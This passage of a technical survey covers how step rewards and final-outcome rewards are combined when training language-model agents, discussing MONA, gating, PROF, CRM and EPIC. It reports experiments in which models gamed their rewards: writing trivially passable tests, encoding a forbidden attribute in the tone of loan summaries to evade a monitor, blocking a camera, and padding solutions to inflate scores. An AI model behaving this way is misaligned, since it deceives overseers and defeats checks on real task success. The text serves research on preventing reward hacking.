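Stuhlmüller and Byun argued the opposite in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The main part of that essay is *The spectrum* (2022), from their research organisation, Ought. They point out that people often trust a plan because they understand it, even without having seen similar plans succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold.

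Stuhlmüller and Byun propose dividing a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and grade them separately. In a literature review, for example, one subtask might be to find candidate papers and another to check whether each paper reports a randomised trial. This would allow training on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to be useful, such as forecasts for the coming decades. It would also leave the system no outcome measure to game. They worry that a very capable system might find it easier to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions than to do what the designer wanted.

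They concede that a system trained as a whole on its final result almost always scores better on any single metric. One reason is that steps can each be perfect on their own and still produce a poor overall result, as in the two-door room in "When a subgoal pays better than the goal". Supervisors can avoid this only if they understand how each step affects the rest of the task.

In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov argued that human supervision is limited and might be better used to specify the outcome more carefully. He also expected the people running such a system to face strong pressure to optimise it for the final metric. The better approach depends on what people can judge more accurately. Checking whether a program passes a thorough test suite is easier than grading every edit, but nobody can check a thirty-year forecast today.

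Early comparisons in mathematics found advantages for both final-answer and step supervision. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that on grade-school word problems, training on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as training on steps and needed fewer labels, but more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used learned scorers to choose among finished solutions to harder problems. A scorer trained on step labels chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained against the scorer, so this result doesn't show that the step scores would have stayed reliable as a reward.

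### How MONA separates steps from outcomes

Rewarding each step does not guarantee that the judgement of a step decides whether the agent learns it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also gets credit for later rewards, so it can learn a step that looks acceptable now and helps it cheat later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing that credit. They call a strategy a multi-step reward hack if it earns a high return in an undesired way and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

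Their method combines myopic optimization, in which each action is trained only on its own reward, with non-myopic approval, in which an overseer estimates how useful the action will be later. In state $s_i$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. This is the same as setting γ to zero after adding the approval. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer expects each step of it to be useful.

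For example, suppose the search agent's true chance of answering correctly matches the potential from the earlier example (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after zero, one and two searches, then falling evenly to 0.3 after nine). Suppose also that the overseer predicts these chances correctly and gives each search an approval equal to the agent's chance of answering correctly after that search. At the start, searching earns 0.5 and answering earns 0.2 on average, so the agent searches. After one search, searching again earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.5 on average, so it searches again. After two, a third search would earn only 0.73 and answering earns 0.8 on average, so the agent answers, as in policy A.

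If ordinary training added up the same approvals, A would earn 2.1 and C would earn 5.2. MONA never adds them up, so it avoids this confusion of value with reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If the approval instead equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state, so the agent can outperform the expert. Both results assume exact values and perfect optimisation.

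### The experiments and their limits

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode, and the third was a small grid. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning used later rewards to train earlier steps.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training taught |
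|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write good tests, then a program that solves the problem | To write tests that are correct but very easy to pass |
| Loan application | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To convey nationality through the tone of the summary |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole, which ends the episode | To block the camera that ends the episode, then push in both boxes |

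In the programming task, another copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The share of these tests that the program passed determined the agent's reward. With ordinary training, the agent earned a high reward but did badly on held-out tests. It did better on those tests when trained with MONA, even though it earned less reward.

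In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty but described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality.

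(In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent gained from mentioning nationality. It still hid the information. The monitor's penalty therefore can't be the whole reason for the hidden signals, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.)

The camera task also tested settings between the two methods. As the agent took more future steps into account, it became more likely to cheat by blocking the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task without cheating at some horizon.

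The evidence comes from simplified settings. In the programming task, the model was told in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so that it would have room to improve. In another environment, two agents could have colluded in auctions, but they never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

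The overseer must predict whether a step will help, without seeing the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval in the loan task on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. The same restriction rules out PRM labels based on whether sampled continuations reach an accepted answer, because such labels bring the outcome back into the step reward.

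MONA also prevents the agent from learning a good strategy whose steps look useless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a mistake. MONA prevented only false improvement in the programming task, but it would probably have prevented a real improvement in Go, where the terminal reward is whether the program wins. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and to consider MONA where they could not tolerate even rare hidden failures.

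Later work on MONA is limited. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the value-iteration version of the camera task. For the PPO version, Heath examined data released by the original researchers, so the figures for that version, 91.5% cheating under ordinary training and none under MONA, are not an independent replication.

Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. The reward was one classifier's estimate of the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the chance that it belonged to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. An agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether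 MONA is safe with a learned overseer. Heath also ran most of the configurations only once.

### Finding the faulty measurement

A designer can wait until the two rewards disagree before deciding which to trust. If the terminal reward marks a rollout as successful but the step scorer rejects its steps, one of the two may be wrong. Which one is more likely to be wrong depends on their error rates and on how often the agent really succeeds.

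Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that are truly good, $v$ the verifier's error rate and $e$ the step scorer's. If their errors are independent, the verifier is at fault in this share of the rollouts that it accepts and the scorer rejects:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,v\,(1-e)}{(1-p)\,v\,(1-e) + p\,(1-v)\,e}.$$

Suppose the verifier is wrong 2% of the time and the step scorer 20%:

| Truly good rollouts | Disagreements in which the verifier is at fault |
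|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 89% |

If the step scorer and the verifier disagree on a task where the agent often succeeds, the less accurate step scorer is usually wrong. When real success is rare, however, most of the suspicious successes are false positives from the verifier, even though it is ten times as accurate as the step scorer. A reasonable rule of thumb is therefore to trust the verifier on tasks the agent can usually do, and to check surprising successes on tasks it usually can't.

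A check on which reward is right should use evidence that neither reward depends on and that the agent can't influence. Repeating the rollout can show whether a success was luck, but a flaw in the verifier will usually affect the repeat too. New tests can reveal such a flaw, as they did in MONA's programming task. Changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's nationality, can also reveal it. If the agent still succeeds under these checks, the step scorer has probably rejected a good plan.

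In the opposite case, the scorer approves the steps but the rollout fails. The agent may have padded its work, a tool may have broken, or the verifier may be too strict. The chemistry checker was too strict because it required numbers to appear verbatim. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show this.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent, which is often untrue. A PRM trained on continuations that the verifier accepted will tend to give high scores to errors the verifier misses. Error rates also change as the policy changes.

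Looking for disagreement also misses cases where both rewards are wrong. In MONA's loan task, the ordinary agent satisfied the monitor and earned a high reward for its decisions. In the programming task, its tests were correct and its programs passed them. A designer who investigated only conflicts between the rewards would have found none in either task.

Rewards can also disagree when both measurements are accurate. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the trained agent did solve more problems, and its next program was indeed worse on average in the test situations. More accurate measurements would not settle which of these matters more. The designer has to decide how much the reward should penalize an extra turn.

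## Ways of combining the two rewards

After the designer sets the value of each reward, the training program has to turn both into one policy update. It can add them, make one conditional on the other, or use the step scores only to select training data. The search agent with a bonus of 0.2 per search is a simple test of these methods, because adding the bonuses to the terminal reward gives policy C (30% correct answers) a higher total reward than policy A (80%).

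### Weighted sums and schedules

The simplest combination is

$$R = wT + (1-w)I,$$

where $T$ is the terminal reward, $I$ is the rollout's total intermediate reward and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Dividing by $w$ turns this into the familiar sum of a terminal reward and a bonus, so the earlier condition on size applies. If $I$ always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of $w = 0.9$ can reverse only policies whose success rates differ by less than about 0.11. At $w = 0.5$ the condition guarantees nothing.

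Xu and colleagues, whose random weights are discussed in "How conflict makes training unstable", keep $I$ in that range with a "plug-and-play verifier". A program picks out the parts of a rollout that a fixed rule can check. In question answering, it checks whether a quoted passage appears in the source. In programming, it reruns the agent's tests, and in mathematics, it checks numerical equalities. The weights of the checks in a rollout add up to at most 1, so the agent can't collect an unlimited reward by repeating a step. The agent keeps this reward even if it never submits a valid answer.

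Capping the process reward does not guarantee agreement with the terminal reward. In the earlier search example, the process reward was also capped at 1, yet more than half of the random weights favoured policy B or C.

Their tests on HotpotQA measure what each kind of reward contributes. HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the passages that support each answer, so a program can also calculate a nearly ideal process reward:

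| Reward used to train the 4-billion-parameter model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% |
| Annotated evidence only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language model's judgment of the steps | 58.3% |
| Outcome and rule-based checks | 60.2% |
| Outcome and annotated evidence | 61.4% |

Rewarding the agent for finding the right evidence did almost nothing by itself but added 3.7 points when combined with the outcome reward. The rule-based checks achieved about two-thirds of that gain without annotations, and with PPO they raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 55.1% to 57.6%. They were less useful for questions about images, where the language-model judge did slightly better (35.2% against 34.5%). The image checks can confirm that the agent cropped the picture as it claimed, but not that it understood the picture.

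Another experiment held the process reward fixed and varied how the program combined it with the outcome. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, collected several correct solutions to each mathematics problem from different models and extracted the intermediate results that the solutions shared. A typical training problem had seven or eight of these "consensus nodes". The process reward was the share of them that a program could find in the new solution. The table gives results for DAPO, a variant of GRPO:

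| Reward | MATH-500, 4B model | MATH-500, 8B model | Response length on hard problems, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 58.4% | 70.6% | 1,761 |
| Equally weighted sum | 60.6% | 70.8% | 5,755 |
| Higher of the two rewards | 59.6% | 76.4% | 2,428 |
| Nodes for one epoch, then final answer | 66.6% | 77.6% | 2,659 |

Adding the two rewards improved accuracy only slightly and more than tripled the length of responses to hard problems. On easy problems, the average length rose from 357 to 2,219. A longer response has more chances to contain a matching formula, and the reward did not penalize length. The process reward cannot exceed 1, so the model did not earn more for each extra step.

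The two-stage schedule did best here. Once the program switches to rewarding the final answer alone, the training objective is identical to the terminal reward, and the earlier reward affects only the policy with which the second stage begins. That policy can be a bad starting point. If the search agent learned policy B in the first stage, it would never answer, so every rollout in the second stage would fail and the terminal reward would provide no signal. Yan and colleagues switched after one pass through the data, when their models reached many nodes but seldom gave the right answer. The models recovered in most experiments, but in one, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and the schedule scored 83.0% on easy word problems, compared with 92.1% after training on answers alone.

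PIES, described under potential-based shaping, also ends with the original reward, but it fades the advice gradually. Neither method provides a way to determine when the agent has learned enough to do without the extra reward.

A design rule called Tiered Reward takes a different approach and sets the sizes of the rewards so that no schedule is necessary. In its basic form, a task has bad end states, good end states and ordinary states in between, and the rewards satisfy

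$$r_{\text{bad}} < \frac{r_{\text{step}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the discounted total reward for wandering forever. A bad ending is worth less than this and reaching the goal is worth more, so the agent gains by reaching the goal sooner and by postponing a bad ending.

To extend this to subgoals, the designer sorts the states into tiers by how close they are to the goal and makes every reward before the goal negative. The penalty for one step in a tier must exceed the total discounted penalty for staying in the next higher tier forever. At γ = 0.9, if the tier nearest the goal has a reward of −1 per step, the tier below it needs a reward below −10, and the next one a reward below −100. Staying at a subgoal then always brings a negative reward, which removes the incentive that kept the boat and the bicycle going in circles.

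The guarantee is weaker than agreement on the best policy. No other policy can reach the good states both sooner and more reliably while also avoiding the bad ones for longer, but the rule does not determine how much reliability can be traded for speed. The rule also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, the penalty grows a hundredfold with each tier, and at γ = 1, a common choice for language models, no finite rewards satisfy the rule.

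### Paying for steps only after a success

With gating, the agent receives its intermediate rewards only if it succeeds. For a terminal reward of 0 or 1, the formula is

$$R = T\,(1 + I).$$

At $b = 0.2$, policy A now earns 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 on average, C earns 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, and B earns nothing. This restores the correct order, and a policy that never answers earns no reward, however large the bonus is.

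Padding can still pay, though, because a successful rollout with nine searches earns more than one with two. A earns more than C as long as

$$0.8\,(1+2b) > 0.3\,(1+9b),$$

which holds for $b$ below about 0.45. How much gating raises the limit depends on how badly the padding hurts:

| Alternative to policy A | Largest safe $b$ without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 searches, 30% correct | 0.071 | 0.45 |
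| 99 searches, 30% correct | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 3 searches, 79% correct | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 9 searches, 80% correct | 0 | 0 |

Gating helps most against behaviour that makes the agent likely to fail. It does little to discourage searches that are merely useless, and if padding doesn't lower the success rate at all, any positive bonus rewards it.

If the bonuses are never negative, gating ensures that every successful rollout outscores every failed one. The policy with the highest average reward may still not be the one that succeeds most often, but capping the total bonus per rollout at $m$ limits the difference. A policy with success rate $p$ then receives between $p$ and $p(1+m)$ on average, so the policy with the highest average reward succeeds at least $1/(1+m)$ times as often as the most successful one. With a cap of 0.5, that is two-thirds as often. Unlike the bound for a plain sum,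 this one remains useful when even the most successful policy seldom succeeds.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The model received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and, only when the verdict was right, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools. They also tested what happens without this gate on the tool reward.

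Without any reward for tool use, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and judged less accurately. When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the model searched far too much, both during and after training, which they attribute to the reward it could earn for tool choices even when its verdict was wrong. With the gate in place, doubling the weight on tool use made no significant difference (89.6% against 86.9% accuracy). Neither figure matches the 91.3% in their main results, so the change in behaviour is more informative than the exact numbers.

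This task is unusually well suited to gating because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so it often receives the gated reward from the start and can learn to search. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would almost never receive it. In a group of 16 failures, all the gated rewards are zero, and the agent learns no more than it would from the terminal reward alone. Gating therefore defeats the main purpose of intermediate rewards on hard tasks. It also doesn't ensure stable training, as FrameThinker's gated run showed.

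### Step scores where the terminal reward is silent

The opposite arrangement uses step scores only when every rollout has failed. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies this rule to each group of rollouts in GRPO. If the group contains both successes and failures, it ignores the step scores and uses the ordinary advantages. If all the answers are wrong, it switches to a PRM. If all are right, it does nothing, which avoids the problem described earlier, where a tiny bonus controls the update when every rollout succeeds.

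For a group of failures, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of the solution. If step $k$ of solution $i$ has the score $r_{i,k}$, every token in step $j$ receives the advantage

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k},$$

where the mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ cover all the steps in the group.

Within a group, the step scores can never override the verifier. They are also used less as the agent improves, without a schedule, because a group uses them only when all its rollouts fail. For an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that would be about 98% of groups of 16. For a group with eight rollouts each from policies A and C, the chance that all 16 fail is about one in seven million. But this does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because all prompts share one network, and habits the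 model learns on problems it can't solve may affect how it answers the others.

Problems on which the model fails every attempt can make up much of the training data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they made up 45.6% of the prompts from the MATH dataset before training and 39.9% after one epoch of ordinary GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the PRM's scores matched the correctness of solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, which is where VeriGate relies on the PRM most.

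Its formula also brings back the problem with adding up step scores. Apart from the division by $\sigma(c)$, these advantages give the usual policy gradient for the sum of all the scores. Take the short and the padded solution from the section "Adding up step scores", and suppose that both reach wrong answers. The mean of all the cumulated scores is 4.45. All three steps of the short solution are below this mean. The padded solution's second step, which contains the mistake, has a cumulated score of 0.4 + 8 × 0.98 = 8.24, so the update would make that step more likely.

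Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same when a new habit adds the same amount to every cumulative score or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The proof doesn't cover padding, which adds more to the early steps than to the late ones. They report average accuracy gains across six benchmarks of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less reward hacking than when the minimum or product of the PRM's scores replaced the verifier. Training can evidently work despite the vulnerability to padding, perhaps because the verifier takes over as soon as one attempt succeeds.

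The "higher of the two rewards" version in the ConsensusBench experiment applies a similar idea to single rollouts. A correct answer receives 1, and a wrong answer receives the share of nodes the model reached. Yan and colleagues designed this rule to stop the model from delaying its answer to reach more nodes. A wrong answer can still receive as much as a correct one if the model reaches every node. If wrong answers instead received 0.1 per search, the search agent would earn 0.84 under A, 0.93 under C and 1.0 under B. Halving the reward for wrong answers would restore the right order, with 0.82 for A, about 0.62 for C and 0.5 for B.

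### Training only on rollouts where the rewards agree

A program can also leave the reward unchanged and use step scores to choose which rollouts to train on. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a filter, PROF, for correct answers with bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to work out how many weighings are needed to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It starts by weighing the two lightest against the two heaviest, which gives no information because the sides would not balance even if all the coins were genuine. It still gets the right answer, two weighings, and receives the full reward.

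They estimated how common this is by having the language model Claude review solutions from a sample of 2,000 that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had written. Of the correct answers, 26.28% had flawed reasoning. Their filter works as follows:

1. The policy writes $n$ solutions to a problem, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong.
2. A PRM scores the steps, and the program takes the average for each solution. It subtracts a penalty if the solution has only one step or more than a set number.
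3. The program separates right from wrong solutions and decides how many of each to keep. It keeps $m$ altogether, divided as evenly as possible.
4. From the right solutions, it keeps those with the highest averages. From the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection (PROF-POS) or those with the lowest averages (PROF-BOTH).
5. GRPO trains on the solutions that remain, with the verifier's result as the only reward.

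The separation in step 3 matters because wrong solutions often contain many good steps. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the solutions together, the filter removed too many of the wrong ones, and this version performed worst.

They compared PROF with a "blend" that added the average step score to the outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Outcome only | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
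|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blend did worse than the outcome reward alone on every model. Models trained on it gave longer and more repetitive responses, which raised the average step score, and the variety of their outputs collapsed. PROF avoided this even with a much weaker PRM, and PROF-POS scored 51.0% with that PRM on the 7-billion-parameter model. PROF has to generate and score solutions that it then discards, but it did better than ordinary GRPO even when both used the same estimated amount of compute.

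The evidence that it improves reasoning is weaker. When the filter discarded half of the correct solutions, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from discarding at random. This implies that the flawed share of the remaining solutions fell from 26% to about 18%. Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct answers from models trained with ordinary GRPO and 6% of those from models trained with PROF. Most of the decline from 26% therefore seems to come from training on outcomes, although the samples before and after training came from different problems.

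The filter also removes few lucky answers on hard problems, where successes are rare and a correct answer is most likely to be luck. Suppose it keeps 8 of 16 solutions, split evenly between correct and incorrect. If only four are correct, it keeps all four, however low the PRM scores them. It discards correct solutions only when there are at least five.

Filtering guarantees that no failure in a group receives a higher reward than a success. But the policy doesn't learn from discarded successes, so a biased scorer can still influence training. Suppose policies A and C each produce eight rollouts, and on average 6.4 of A's answers and 2.4 of C's are right. If the scorer always prefers C's longer rollouts and the program keeps four right answers, 2.4 come from C and 1.6 from A. If the program selects four wrong answers at random, about 0.9 come from A and 3.1 from C. A still has more successes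 than failures, so the update favours A. PROF-BOTH would also choose the wrong answers by score, keeping 1.6 from A and 2.4 from C, so each policy's successes and failures would cancel.

This may be why PROF-BOTH did worse than ordinary GRPO on the Llama model, whose solutions differ in style from those the Qwen PRM was trained on. Ye and colleagues also recommend PROF-POS when the PRM is less reliable.

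Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to objectives other than process and outcome in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*. They consider models trained on pairs of responses to prefer one response to the other, and call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. For two objectives and certain training methods, they prove that a pair is consistent if and only if the second objective's contribution to the update does not oppose the first's. This is a form of update agreement, but it applies to one pair at a time and depends on the accuracy of the scores.

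They tested the idea on a model that already refused harmful requests and now had to become more helpful:

| Training data | Harmless responses | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs prevented the damage but also lost most of the gain in helpfulness. The researchers therefore sampled eight new responses for each prompt and, from these and the original two, chose the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. With these pairs, 84.4% of responses were harmless and the model won 71.1% of the helpfulness comparisons. If a filter removes too much, then, sampling more rollouts may help more than admitting the conflicting ones. PROF also samples more solutions than it uses.

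### Step rewards derived from the outcome

If the step rewards are shares of the terminal reward, there should be nothing left to reconcile. Let $v_t$ be the agent's chance of success after step $t$, and give each step the change $v_t - v_{t-1}$. At the end, the chance of success is either 1 or 0, which is the terminal reward itself, so the step rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(v_t-v_{t-1}) = v_N - v_0 = T - v_0.$$

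As in potential-based shaping, the ranking of policies doesn't change. Errors in the intermediate values can credit the wrong steps, but the agent's objective can change only if the terminal value is wrong.

Sampling many continuations from every step gives an estimate of the values but takes considerable computation. Most recent methods use estimates that need less computation, and they differ in how they treat the final value.

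Xu and colleagues describe information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO) as rewarding each step for how much it raises the policy's own probability of giving the correct answer. If $q_t$ is this probability after step $t$, the rewards add up to $q_N - q_0$. IGPO combines them with the outcome reward. Dou's document rewards were similar but used a frozen copy of the model.

This total depends on what the agent could answer, whereas the terminal reward depends on the answer it gives. In the earlier example, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over two searches and falls to 0.3 after nine. With equal weights, policy A earns 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and policy C earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. But an agent that searches twice and then makes empty queries until it runs out of turns could earn 0.6, more than policy C, without answering. Subtracting $q_N$ at the end of every rollout would prevent this, as resetting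 a potential does.

Stepwise progress attribution (SPA-RL) trains a separate model to assign a contribution $\hat c_t$ to each step of an agent's rollout. It fits the contributions so that their sum matches the terminal reward, by making

$$\Big(\sum_{t}\hat c_t - T\Big)^2$$

as small as possible. The sum is exact only if this error is zero. On rollouts unlike its training data, the model may assign too much. If it overestimated policy C's rollouts by 0.6 on average, C would appear to earn 0.9 and overtake A. SPA-RL also adds a reward for actions that the environment can execute, which is a separate intermediate reward and not a share of the outcome.

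Implicit step rewards come from a comparison of two language models. In PRIME, a method for mathematics and programming, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of the token rewards over a solution predicts the verifier's result. This sum is exactly the model's score for the whole solution, but the score is only a prediction of the outcome. Training requires no labels for individual steps. PRIME keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on new solutions to limit the prediction error, so it needs a verifier throughout. iStar, a version for agents, learns from comparisons between better and worse rollouts and rewards each action instead of each token.

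Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed conditional reward modelling (CRM), which expresses the connection as a chain of probabilities. Their model estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ makes the first fatal mistake given that every earlier step was sound. The chance that a solution with $N$ steps contains no such mistake is then

$$S(N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N}\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

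Each step receives the reward $\log(1-h(t))$, and these rewards sum to $\log S(N)$. No reward is positive, so extra steps can't raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues justify these rewards by the theorem on potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. In their main setting, however, no verifier provides a terminal reward. If the final potential were zero, as the theorem requires, every rollout would have the same total reward and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The policy instead learns from the final potential, $\log S(N)$, which is not set to zero. This may be a good signal, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is, and how well it agrees with success depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

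Even with perfect probabilities, the agreement would be incomplete, because averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can rank policies differently from averaging the probabilities themselves. Suppose half of one policy's solutions are 99% likely to be right and the other half 1%, while all of another policy's solutions are 40% likely to be right. The first policy succeeds more often, 50% of the time, but its average reward is lower, at −2.31 compared with −0.92, because the logarithm lowers the average much more for the 1% solutions than it raises it for the 99% solutions.

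In their experiments, CRM worked well without a verifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary PRM scores, the reward climbed while accuracy fell and the solutions became almost entirely repetitive. With CRM, accuracy kept improving. The following figures are averages over their six benchmarks:

| Step rewards | Without verified answers | With verified answers |
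|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM's lead over training on verified answers alone comes largely from three small sets of competition problems, where one or two questions can change a score by several points. On the three larger benchmarks, CRM trained without verified answers averaged 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for training on verified answers alone. The stability of CRM's training is stronger evidence for the method than the size of its lead.

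Learning error can make step rewards unreliable even when they add up correctly by construction. In another experiment, versions of CRM trained with different amounts of data on where the first mistake occurred were used to choose the best of several solutions on MATH-500. With all the data, accuracy rose from 53.0% when choosing among 8 solutions to 56.6% among 128. With only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, it fell from 47.0% to 38.2%. The step rewards still added up to the model's estimate of success, but having more solutions to choose from meant more chances to pick one that the model overrated. Reinforcement learning also searches for such solutions, then trains the policy to produce more of them.

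Where a verifier is available, the designer can restore an exact sum by calculating the last step's reward from the verified result:

$$r_N = T - \sum_{t<N} r_t.$$

Every rollout then has a total reward of exactly $T$, whatever step rewards the learned model assigned. If those rewards total 0.9 in a failed rollout, where $T = 0$, the last step receives −0.9. This keeps the objective unchanged but can penalize a sound last step for an earlier mistake, so the step rewards still need to be accurate to help the agent learn faster.

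## Checking consistency before and during training

If the step rewards add up to the terminal reward by construction, the two agree. Most reward designs have no such guarantee, so the designer has to look for conflicts. Some checks need only the reward's formula, while others need a batch of rollouts or a training run. The earlier checks take less compute, but they depend more on the designer's guesses about what the agent will do.

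### Loops, delays and hand-made rollouts

A loop is a sequence of steps that brings the agent back to an equivalent situation. The designer can check a loop by adding up its intermediate rewards. If the total is positive, the agent can collect it repeatedly, as the boat and the bicycle agent did. In a small environment, a program can search for such loops. A language-model agent's conversation grows with every turn and never repeats exactly, so the designer has to decide which differences matter. For instance, running the same query twice lengthens the conversation but leaves the agent no closer to an answer.

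To check whether the rewards encourage delay, the designer picks a state in which the agent could finish and compares finishing now with taking one more step first. The agent gains by delaying if the reward for the extra step exceeds the terminal reward it can expect to lose by taking that step.

Both checks look for violations of best-policy agreement, but they can miss some. For example, they miss the 24-step route through the maze because it contained no loop and ended at the exit. The loop check can also reject a sound reward. At $b = 0.05$, the search agent gains reward from every repeated search, yet policy A is still the best. Potential-based shaping can produce rewards for waiting, which are also harmless.

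The designer can also write bad rollouts by hand and score them with the training code, as Gao and colleagues did with damaged solutions. For an agent, these might include rollouts that repeat tool calls, guess immediately, run out of turns, or reach a correct answer after many useless steps. Scoring each one within a group of ordinary rollouts helps, since GRPO trains on advantages rather than raw rewards.

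This tests rollout agreement only for the chosen pairs, so it misses any trick the designer didn't think of. A good reward can also fail the test by chance, as in the example with fast and slow servers.

### EPIC and its regret bound

Other methods compare two reward functions as a whole, without training an agent on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward $R$ to a canonical form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and jumping to a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m(x)$ over all states. The canonical reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is then

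$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the reward for leaving $s$ and $m(s)$ fall by the same amount. The formula subtracts $m(s)$, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of the potential of $s'$ in the same way and remove any constant.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

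$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change it.

A small distance limits how much the agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ the best for $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

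$K$ gets smaller as the coverage distribution more closely matches the moves these two policies make. If the distribution leaves out any of those moves, no finite $K$ exists and the bound does not apply.

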